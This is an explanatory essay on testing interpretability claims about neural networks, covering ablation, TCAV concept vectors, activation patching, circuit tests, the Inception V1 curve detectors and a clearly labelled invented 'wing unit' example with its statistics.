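In a 2018 paper, Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much overall accuracy depended on it. They warned that trying to understand a network through its most selective units might be misleading. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding about overall accuracy, and even found that removing more selective units tended to reduce it less. But for the class most affected by each removal, accuracy fell more when the unit was more selective. Both results can hold because a unit that matters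 for two classes out of 365 can have little effect on the average.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered to most classes, some only to particular classes and some to none. A researcher who tests a wing unit should therefore report the result for each kind of bird. An average over every class in ImageNet, most of which have no wings, could hide a large effect.

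A network can also do without units of this kind. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the fifth layer itself, far fewer units matched a labelled concept, and removing any one unit from that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most. Overall accuracy was only two points lower. This supports Freiesleben and König's argument that dropout spreads information over many units. The earlier comparison of networks could not test that argument properly because its dropout was in later layers.

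The experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos raised or lowered selectivity during training support the same conclusion. Freiesleben reports that in a follow-up study, lowering selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in the images, while raising it could improve their resistance to some adversarial changes. High selectivity is thus one way for a network to store information about a class, and it has both benefits and drawbacks.

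### When removing a unit changes nothing

Removing a unit that seems meaningful sometimes has hardly any effect. Freiesleben cites as an example a 2019 study by Donnelly and Roegiest of the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Such a unit may still play a part in the output, because the network may have another unit that does the same job.

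*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the smallest possible example. An input *X* is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output *Y* is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

*A* = *X*, *B* = *X*, *Y* = *A* or *B*

Fixing *A* at 0 leaves *Y* equal to *B*, which equals *X*, so the output does not change for any input. Fixing *B* at 0 changes nothing either. A researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both makes the output always 0. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, because either cause would have been enough on its own.

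It also means that ablations of this kind can't identify the correct explanation. "The network uses *A*", "the network uses *B*" and "the network uses both" all predict the outputs perfectly when the researcher switches off whatever each explanation leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple and nothing in the network distinguishes *A* from *B*.

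Changing a unit in the other direction does show which units the network uses. If *X* is 0 and the researcher sets *A* to 1, the output becomes 1, which would not happen if the network used only *B*. Setting *B* to 1 has the same effect, so the network uses both. This is an activation swap, because 1 is the value *A* would have if *X* were 1.

The effect of a swap can depend on its direction. Moving *A*'s value from an input of 0 into a run on an input of 1 does nothing, because *B* is still 1. If a bird classifier has two such wing units, removing one while the classifier processes a bird with visible wings may have no effect, while activating it for a bird with hidden wings changes the scores. The researcher should therefore try both removing and activating a unit before deciding that it plays no part.

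In a real network, the second pathway may be hard to find. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs of units, and the pathway could be spread over many units or located in another layer. Some language models have later components that become active only when an earlier one is missing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its example was easy because the two pathways were known in advance, and that finding the interventions that separate them in larger networks is an open problem.

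If ablating a unit has no measurable effect, that is evidence that the network does not need the unit, but only weak evidence that the network does not use it.

### TCAV and the influence of a concept

Researchers can also test whether a concept influences a classifier without first choosing a unit. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) for this purpose. The findings about fire engines and aprons came from TCAV.

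To test whether stripes matter to a network's classification of zebras, the researcher collects photographs of striped things and random photographs. Thirty examples of a concept were enough in one case. The researcher records one layer's activations as the network processes both sets, then trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The *concept vector* **v** is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

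The next step is to calculate how the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. For a photograph *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations and *h* the function that turns them into the zebra score. The *directional derivative* is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · **v**

Here ∇*h* lists how fast the zebra score rises with each unit's activation. Suppose a layer has two units, and the score rises by 2 when the first unit's activation increases by 1 and falls by 1 when the second's increases by 1. If **v** is (0.6, 0.8), then *S* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1), or 0.4. Because *S* is positive, making the activations slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score for this photograph.

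The *TCAV score* is the proportion of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 80 out of 100, the score is 0.80. The score counts only the sign of *S*, so a concept that barely affects any photograph can score as high as one that strongly affects them all. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could include the size of *S*. The derivative also describes only the effect of very small changes. If several units already signal stripes and the zebra score has levelled off, a slightly stronger stripe signal will make no difference, even if the zebra score depended on stripes to reach that level.

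### Testing a concept vector against random images

Any two sets of photographs give a vector, even if the photographs within each set have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with the same concept photographs and a new random set each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept makes no difference. In their experiments, this removed some misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" in zebras.

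The test is easier to pass than it looks, because with 500 repetitions a small departure from 0.5 is enough. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. A more serious problem is that the repetitions all use the same concept photographs. Thirty photographs picked at random will differ from the average photograph in some accidental way, such as being slightly greener, and that difference will push all 500 vectors in a similar direction. Their scores may then be consistently above or below 0.5 even though the "concept" is meaningless.

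A stricter test would compare the score for stripes with the scores that the same procedure gives to random sets of photographs, which represent no concept. The researcher could choose 100 random sets of 30 photographs, run the same 500 repetitions on each, and measure how far each set's average score is from 0.5. If the average for stripes is further from 0.5 than all but two of the random averages, the p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03.

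Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on images without captions to see how much each relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for picture and caption closely followed these results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at heatmaps from two of the networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

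This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two very different cues. Distinguishing wings from feathers is harder because the same photographs usually contain both.

### What a concept vector can leave out

A vector learned from Freiesleben's orange basketballs may represent orange rather than basketballs. The t-test can't detect this, because orange is a real property of the photographs and gives consistent scores. One remedy is to replace the random photographs with photographs of other orange objects. Kim and colleagues do something similar with *relative* concept vectors, which separate one concept from related ones, such as stripes from dots and meshes.

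The result also depends on which image collection is used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learned vectors for 32 concepts in one scene classifier from two annotated image collections. The vectors from both collections generally identified their concepts well. For "ceiling", the AUC was 0.97 with one collection and 0.93 with the other. Yet the cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept averaged only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

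A layer has many directions that separate ceilings from other things, and different image collections yield different ones. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other, so the things that tend to appear with dogs will differ too. The network may respond quite differently to changes along the vectors from the two collections. A researcher should therefore repeat the analysis with at least one independent collection, preferably one that resembles the classifier's training photographs.

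The same problem affects labels for units. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 units twice, once with each collection, and 60 received very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether a classifier could be using some of the concepts offered as explanations. They trained simple classifiers to recognize the concepts from the features of a separate network trained on ImageNet, and compared the results with how well the scene classifier recognized its own classes. The explanation for "bathroom", for example, consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. If a network can recognize bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it probably doesn't identify a bathroom mainly by finding the bathtub.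 But the scene classifier's own features might make bathtubs easier to recognize, and the classifier could also combine several unreliable cues into a reliable answer, so the comparison casts doubt on the explanation without refuting it.

A more basic limitation is that TCAV needs examples of the concept. Freiesleben points out that it can't find the non-human concepts a model relies on, because nobody can supply photographs of them. If a classifier relies mostly on a fine plumage pattern and slightly on wings, TCAV could correctly show that wings matter without revealing the pattern. A high score for "wing" is therefore evidence that wings have some influence, but it doesn't measure how much of the decision remains unexplained.

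### Effects through a pathway the network does not normally use

An intervention can also change the output in exactly the expected way without revealing how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues show how this happens when a researcher swaps activations along a direction instead of swapping a whole component. If **a** and **b** are a layer's activations on two inputs, swapping along **v** gives

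**b** + (**v** · **a** − **v** · **b**)**v**

Suppose one direction in a layer has the value 4 for photographs with wings and 0 for photographs without, but it has no effect on the later layers. Another direction could change the label if it were active, but it is 0 for both kinds of photograph. Neither the first direction, which Makelov and colleagues call *disconnected*, nor the second, which they call *dormant*, is a wing feature that the network uses.

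Now suppose the researcher swaps activations along the diagonal between the disconnected and dormant directions, (disconnected + dormant) / √2. The photograph with wings has activations of (4, 0), and the one without has (0, 0). After the swap, the second photograph has activations of (2, 2). The change in the disconnected direction doesn't affect the later layers, but the 2 in the dormant direction does, and the label changes as if a wing had appeared. The swap has copied wing information from a direction that has no effect on the label into one that can change the label but normally carries no wing information.

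Some methods can select such a diagonal because they search for the direction along which swapping activations best produces the intended change in output. Makelov and colleagues found cases of this in language models performing two tasks, one of which was recalling facts. They argue that such directions are common in layers where the next step discards much of the information, because the rest of the network ignores many directions in those layers.

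They think swapping along directions can still be useful. In one of the same tasks, they found a direction that did represent the information the model used, and they supported this with further experiments on how the surrounding components produced and used it. They also consider the method less prone to error when applied to the main stream of activations, which all of a language model's layers read from and add to.

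In the wing example, a researcher could detect the problem by swapping along each part of the diagonal separately. Neither swap would have an effect, because the disconnected part does nothing by itself and the dormant part has the same value in both photographs. If a direction works only by combining two parts that have no effect separately, the network probably doesn't use it as a wing feature.

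A concept vector in TCAV can mislead for a related reason. If nearly all of the vector lies along directions that don't affect the later layers, the small remainder alone determines the sign of the derivative. The vector could then identify wings very well while its TCAV score reflects something else.

### Testing a whole circuit

A wing unit gets its input from earlier units and passes its output to later ones, so many researchers try to explain a behaviour with a *circuit*, a small set of connected components thought to produce it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents three strict tests for circuits in language models.

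The first test checks whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. The researchers cut every connection outside the circuit and fill in the missing values with zeros or with activations from an altered input. If the circuit performs as well, it and the full model should be equally likely to do better on a random example of the task. For the second test, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's performance is statistically independent of the full model's. If it isn't, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.

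The third test checks for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit, assume these are irrelevant, and measure the effect of cutting them. If cutting a connection in the original circuit has no larger effect, that connection is probably unnecessary too.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were in models built by hand to contain a known circuit, and the other four were published discoveries in trained models.

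| Circuit | Performs like the model | Contains all the relevant information | Has no unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating earlier text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing descriptions of code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identifying indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hand-built circuits show that a correct explanation can pass all three tests. The circuits that failed still have some value, since Shi and colleagues also found that they were far from random parts of the model. Removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model, so those two could be improved by making them smaller.

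Passing any of the three tests is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes when the data fail to reject it. With few examples, even a poor circuit could pass. This puts the burden of proof on whoever doubts the circuit rather than on whoever proposes it. Shi and colleagues also offer a test that reverses this burden, with the null hypothesis that the circuit is no more faithful to the model than a chosen proportion of random circuits. A circuit for recognizing wings should pass both kinds of test, and its parts would still need separate tests of what they respond to.

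### Checking whether an explanation reproduces the output

Some methods find directions automatically, so they don't need named concepts. For each class, they list directions, illustrate each one with image patches, and score its importance. Kumar and Ahuja tested whether such explanations are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what the network computes.

Their measure multiplies the strength of each direction in an image by the importance that the explanation assigns to it, adds up the results to get a score for each class, and compares these scores with the network's own. One of the two error figures is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities, so 0 means the probabilities are identical and values near 1 mean they hardly overlap.

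Kumar and Ahuja checked the measure on explanations whose quality they knew. A perfect explanation, copied from the weights of the network's last layer, had an error of 0. Randomizing the importance scores raised the error to 0.86, and randomizing the directions as well raised it to 0.88. Two older measures failed this check. One gave a perfect score to explanations with random importance scores, because it ignored those scores. The other used an extra network, with a million parameters, trained to reconstruct the activations from the explanation. In one version of this measure, completely random directions reproduced the classifier's top label 97.6% of the time, while the perfect explanation did so only 9% of the time.

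Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classified photographs of objects, with five directions per class. Sparse autoencoders did best, with an error of 0.195, and the errors of the other six methods ranged from 0.38 to 0.93. On a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's answers differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. They conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

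That verdict depends on how much error is acceptable. The sparse autoencoder gave the same top label as the classifier for 99.2% of the object photographs, which may be enough for someone who only wants to know why the classifier chose that label. But random importance scores with perfect directions gave the right top label 97.5% of the time, so agreement on the label is a weak test of the stated importances. The measure is also a demanding test for methods whose importance scores were meant to rank directions, because it uses those scores as exact weights.

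The study covers only the last layer, where the network's calculation is a weighted sum. A wing unit in an earlier layer affects the label through further layers, and Kumar and Ahuja say their measure doesn't apply there. Even in the last layer, a low error shows only that the directions account for the output. In their check, the perfect explanation was the network's own weights, which need not correspond to anything a person could name.

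## Two claims tested from start to finish

Few names for units are as well supported by evidence as "curve detector", which refers to ten units in an early layer of Inception V1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) calls them probably the best-characterized neurons in the network. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. For example, one responds to an arc that bulges upwards and another to an arc that bulges to the left.

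Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for calling these units curve detectors in 2020, and the same six researchers published a longer study of the units that year. They chose curves partly because a computer can easily draw them and only a few layers separate the units from the pixels. The case therefore shows what strong evidence for a label looks like, but not how often labels are right.

The team distinguished several claims. The curve itself should cause a unit's response, rather than something that tends to appear with curves. The unit should respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and have no important second function. Together, the units should respond to curves in every orientation. None of these claims is about whether the network's labels depend on the units.

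### Evidence from images

Feature visualizations of these units always show curves, even when the procedure rewards differences between the images. This is evidence against a unit responding about equally to curves and to something unrelated, because the procedure should then have produced images of both. As the team pointed out, this result doesn't rule out a second kind of image that activates the unit only weakly.

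To study weaker responses, the researchers took equal numbers of patches of ImageNet photographs from successive intervals across the whole activation range of unit 379, which is active in only about 11% of cases. One of them, Nick Cammarata, sorted more than 800 patches into four groups without seeing their activations: curves in the expected orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation, and patches without a curve.

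The strongest activations reliably occurred on curves in the expected orientation, and weaker ones on curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. The label therefore describes more than a handful of extreme images. But strong activations are so rare that, once the team adjusted for how often each activation level occurs, most of the patches Cammarata would call curves activated the unit weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and for the same reason gave no figure for the share of curves that the unit detects.

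They preferred to measure how much each group contributes to the unit's average activation. For example, 90 patches with an activation of 10 contribute 900 to the total, while two patches with an activation of 500 contribute 1,000. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's activation.

The other 45% is the weakest point in the case. When the team visualized which earlier units had contributed to the response, they found subtle curves in many of these patches. They suggested that unit 379 detects some curves better than a person does. They may be right, but they proposed this after seeing the mismatch, and the person who had missed the curves was one of the researchers. A second person could have tested this explanation by looking for subtle curves in patches that did and didn't activate the unit, without knowing which were which.

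Many of the photographs that activate unit 379 most strongly show clocks, so it might be a clock detector. The team checked this by calculating how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to unit 379's activation. This calculation is more dependable than most heatmaps because the unit's total, before the network replaces negative values with zero, is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. The contributions came mainly from the curves in the photographs.

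The team tested the clock explanation more directly by drawing plain curves with different orientations and radii. Some of these raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. A unit that responded to clocks, or to some texture common on curved objects, should not have responded so strongly to a bare arc. The test was severe because the unit should have failed it under most rival explanations.

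Another possible explanation is that the unit responds to any edge running in roughly the right direction. Straight edges activate it somewhat, within a narrow band of orientations. The team therefore drew angles made of two straight lines and gradually rounded them into arcs. The unit's maximum response increased at each step, so it responds more strongly to curves than to corners. The team couldn't test every possible shape, and an untested one might activate the unit as strongly as a curve does.

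The drawings also showed a difference from the human concept. Changes in a curve's orientation or radius that a person would barely notice could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

In another experiment, the team rotated photographs that activated one of the units. As the photographs turned, that unit's activation gradually fell and the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose. Rotation doesn't alter the colours or objects in a photograph, so this result counts against any explanation based on colours or objects regardless of their orientation. The ten units left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of orientations. The team explained this partly by "double curve" units, which respond to two orientations and help to fill the gaps.

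### Evidence from the network's weights

Each curve detector receives most of its input from simpler curve and line units in earlier layers. The weights from an early curve unit with a similar orientation are positive along an arc and small or negative around it. The detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that lie along the same arc. Early units with the opposite orientation reduce its activation.

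Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause of activation. That makes a strong second function unlikely, but they don't understand the role of many small weights, and these could add up on unusual images.

One of the seven arguments for curve detectors is based on how the next layer uses their output. Units there that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors in the expected way, which is good evidence that the network computes with these detectors. But none of the seven arguments measures how much accuracy the network loses when someone removes the detectors, so we don't know from them how much the network's labels depend on the detectors.

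For the last argument, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used what they had learned about how the detectors work to set the weights of a small network by hand, around 50,000 in all. On drawn curves, its units responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The proposed mechanism is therefore enough to produce curve detection, which rules out the possibility that it only sounds like an explanation. A different mechanism might produce similar responses, though, and the handmade detectors worked less well with colours and textures than the trained ones, so the account is incomplete.

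None of the seven arguments includes a null model either. Comparing the network with untrained copies would have shown how much of the tuning comes from training. Random weights seem very unlikely to produce ten units with matching arcs of weights, but the comparison takes little compute and could have checked this.

### Replications and a reinterpretation

In 2020, the team had seen curve detectors in several other convolutional networks but called this evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found them in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them. The study trained sparse autoencoders on every layer and repeated the test with drawn curves. Several features in the second layer each responded to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered the full 360 degrees. This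 replicates one of the original tests in a very different architecture, using directions instead of single units.

Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to Inception V1. Some of the features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled gaps in the orientations those detectors covered. One of the "double curve" units split mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both orientations. When Gorton made the autoencoder sparser, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. So the unit was probably a mixture of two curve features. Gorton describes the work as an early report based on examples and doesn't claim to show systematically that other units behave the same way.

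More recently, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether the individual unit is the right thing to name. Its method groups directions into blocks, and one block was active for curves of every orientation. The paper argues that the curve detectors all read from a single continuous representation of orientation, and that dividing it into separate detectors fragments it.

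They also studied how the block's output changes as a drawn curve rotates through a full circle. They split this change into waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per rotation. The first three waves accounted for about 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. As a null model, they kept the first wave, replaced the rest of the input with equally strong random noise, and repeated the analysis. The second and third waves then accounted for 0.04% each.

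This rules out noise as the source of those waves, but it was an easy null hypothesis to reject. A unit that responds to a narrow range of orientations automatically produces such waves, so ten separate curve detectors would also have done better than noise. The block had 16 dimensions, enough for ten separate directions. The result is therefore consistent with a continuous representation but doesn't exclude a set of separate detectors. Cammarata also worked on this study, so it isn't a fully independent check on the original one.

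Fel and colleagues don't dispute that the ten units respond to curves. But if they are right, "this unit responds to curves near one orientation" is a safer description than "this unit is the network's concept of an upward curve".

### Why dog heads and wings are harder

The curve-detector label is less secure just one layer later. One unit there looked like a detector for upward curves, but it also responded to curves at two other angles. Photographs then showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The original team thought "tilted circle" described it better, but said this was partly a matter of judgement. Testing the unit only with drawn arcs could have led to the wrong label.

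Drawings worked well for curves because orientation and radius capture most of what matters about a simple arc. Dog heads vary in too many ways, including breed, pose, age and lighting, to be described by a few numbers. Olah and colleagues suggest using a three-dimensional model to produce images of a dog's head from many angles, but they acknowledge that some of their tests take a lot of effort for features like this. A realistic model would also have fur, eyes and a snout in every view. To find out which of these features activates the unit, a researcher would need images of hairless dog heads, furry objects that aren't dogs, and faces with the parts in the wrong places.

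They also concede that a unit for fur texture could be highly correlated with one for a dog's body, even though the two respond to importantly different things. A plain arc on a blank background avoids this problem because it contains no fur.

For one group of dog-head units, the evidence goes beyond correlation. Over three layers, the network has separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later unit combines them. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. Merely detecting a jumble of fur, eyes and snouts would not require this arrangement.

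However, the parts also influence the later units without passing through the two pathways. Interpreting the weights also depends on naming the earlier units correctly. If the names "eye", "snout", "fur" and "tongue" each independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be about 66%. The names of the units that feed into a curve detector are easier to check, since they refer to lines and edges a few steps from the pixels.

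When people rated how interpretable the features in the vision-transformer study were, scores were generally lower in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. Some middle-layer features seemed to respond to things like the subtle space between two objects. The higher scores in late layers are only weak evidence for a label such as "wing", because an easily recognizable set of photographs gets a good score whether the unit responds to wings, feathers or whole birds.

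### An invented wing unit

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A researcher is studying a layer of 512 units in a bird classifier and has found one whose feature visualization contains wing-like shapes. Before testing it, the researcher writes down what "a wing detector that the classifier relies on" will mean:

- The unit distinguishes photographs with and without wings better than the best direction in a randomly rotated layer.
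- It responds to the shape of a wing even without feathers.
- Removing it reduces accuracy more than removing a random unit does.

The null hypothesis is that at least one of these statements is false. The researcher will reject it only if all three tests give p-values below 0.05.

The researcher uses one set of photographs to find the layer's best unit for wings, which is the unit with the suggestive picture. It has an AUC of 0.86 on held-out photographs. The researcher then repeats the whole search in 99 randomly rotated copies of the layer. Three copies yield an AUC at least as high, so the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. The unit passes the first test, and a researcher who stopped here could report a statistically significant wing unit.

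For the second test, the researcher uses new images in four groups. One group shows photographed wings cut into small pieces and shuffled, which keeps the feather pattern but destroys the outline. Another shows silhouettes, which keep the outline but have no feathers.

| Images | Mean activation | Increase over images without wings |
|---|---|---|
| Intact wings | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Scrambled feather texture | 0.72 | 0.62 |
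| Featherless wing silhouettes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| No wings | 0.10 | – |

Texture alone reproduces 89% (0.62 / 0.70) of the increase that intact wings produce, while shape alone reproduces 7%. The small remainder could come from texture and shape together, or from noise. The difference of 0.05 between silhouettes and images without wings has a p-value of 0.08, so the unit fails the second test.

This explains how the unit could pass the first test without being a wing detector, since photographs with visible wings usually show more feathers.

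Real networks contain units that respond more to shape than to texture, or the reverse. *Shape or Texture* (2021) identified the most shape-specific and texture-specific neurons in ResNet-50 networks and removed them. Removing shape-specific neurons damaged shape recognition more in a network trained on repainted images than in one trained on ordinary photographs. How much a network relies on these neurons therefore depends on its training, and a bird classifier trained on ordinary photographs might not need a unit for wing shape.

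A defender of the wing label could object that the silhouettes weakened the response because their format was unfamiliar. The researcher could check this with photographs of wings in which an artist has replaced the feathers with smooth skin. But the objection could only explain the weak response. It isn't evidence that the unit responds to shape.

In the third test, removing the unit lowers the classifier's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The researcher also removes 99 randomly chosen units, one at a time, and 17 of these removals lower accuracy by at least as much. The p-value is therefore (17 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.18. The classifier may still use the unit, because other units may compensate when it is missing.

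Units that are selective but not essential have also been found in a real network. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) studied units in ResNet-50 that respond mainly to particular classes. These units appeared in the first few rounds of training and were important then, but later in training the researchers could suppress them with little effect on final accuracy. The researchers suggest that the class-selective units in a finished network are left over from early training.

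The claim needs all three statements to be true, so its overall p-value is the largest of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.18. A p-value of 0.18 is too high to reject the default hypothesis. Dropping the statement about accuracy would not be enough to support the label, because the overall p-value would still be 0.08.

### What the failed test leaves open

The researcher hasn't shown that the default is true. A real wing detector could easily fail one of three tests by chance, and the classifier might recognize wings through other units or through a direction that combines many units.

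The shape effect is uncertain, but the data limit its likely size. Assuming a one-sided test and roughly normal errors, an effect of 0.05 with a p-value of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.036, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.12. Even at the top of that range, shape alone would produce only about 17% of the increase seen with intact wings. Detecting a true effect of 0.05 with 80% probability would take about three times as many images. The researcher should set the number of images beforehand and collect a new set, because adding to the old one until the p-value falls below 0.05 would make a false positive more likely.

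The evidence strongly favours texture over shape, much more clearly than the overall p-value suggests. If the unit responded mainly to the shape of wings, the silhouettes should have activated it nearly as much as intact wings, and the scrambled images hardly at all, but almost the opposite happened.

It would still be premature to rename the unit "feather texture", because the scrambled images have other properties besides feathers. They contain fine, repeating, high-contrast lines, and cutting up the photographs adds sharp edges where the pieces meet. Fish scales or roof tiles might activate the unit just as much. The researcher also settled on the name only after seeing the results. Chance is a smaller concern, since a difference of 0.62 would be about 17 standard errors if the measurements were as noisy as those for the silhouettes.

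"Feather texture" is therefore a new hypothesis that needs fresh data. The next set of images could include feathers, fur, scales, tiles and palm leaves, with similar contrast and equally fine patterns. Some of the feathers should be on hats or pillows, away from any bird. The researcher should also scramble photographs of smooth objects in the same way, to see whether the cuts alone activate the unit. Before running the test, the researcher should state how much stronger the response to feathers has to be.

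If the unit responds clearly more strongly to feathers than to any of the alternatives, it may still be responding to something people have a word for, though not to wings. If it responds just as strongly to tiles and palm leaves, a better description would be a fine repeating pattern, which birdwatchers don't use to identify birds.

### A model report of the wing result

A paper could report the invented result like this:

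Of the layer's 512 units, the one that best distinguished photographs with and without visible wings had an AUC of 0.86 on held-out photographs. The same search did at least as well in 3 of 99 randomly rotated copies of the layer (p = 0.04). The unit's mean activation was 0.80 for intact wings, 0.72 for scrambled feather texture, 0.15 for featherless wing silhouettes and 0.10 for images without wings. The effect of wing shape alone was small and uncertain (0.05, p = 0.08). Removing the unit reduced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, but 17 of 99 randomly chosen units had at least as large an effect (p = 0.18). The claim that the unit detects wings and that the classifier relies on it had to pass all three tests, so its overall p-value is the largest of the three, 0.18, and the data do not support it. The data also do not show that the classifier ignores wings, because other units or combinations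 of units may represent them. The unit's response to wings may be mostly a response to feather texture, but that hypothesis came from these data and needs to be tested on new images that include other fine textures.
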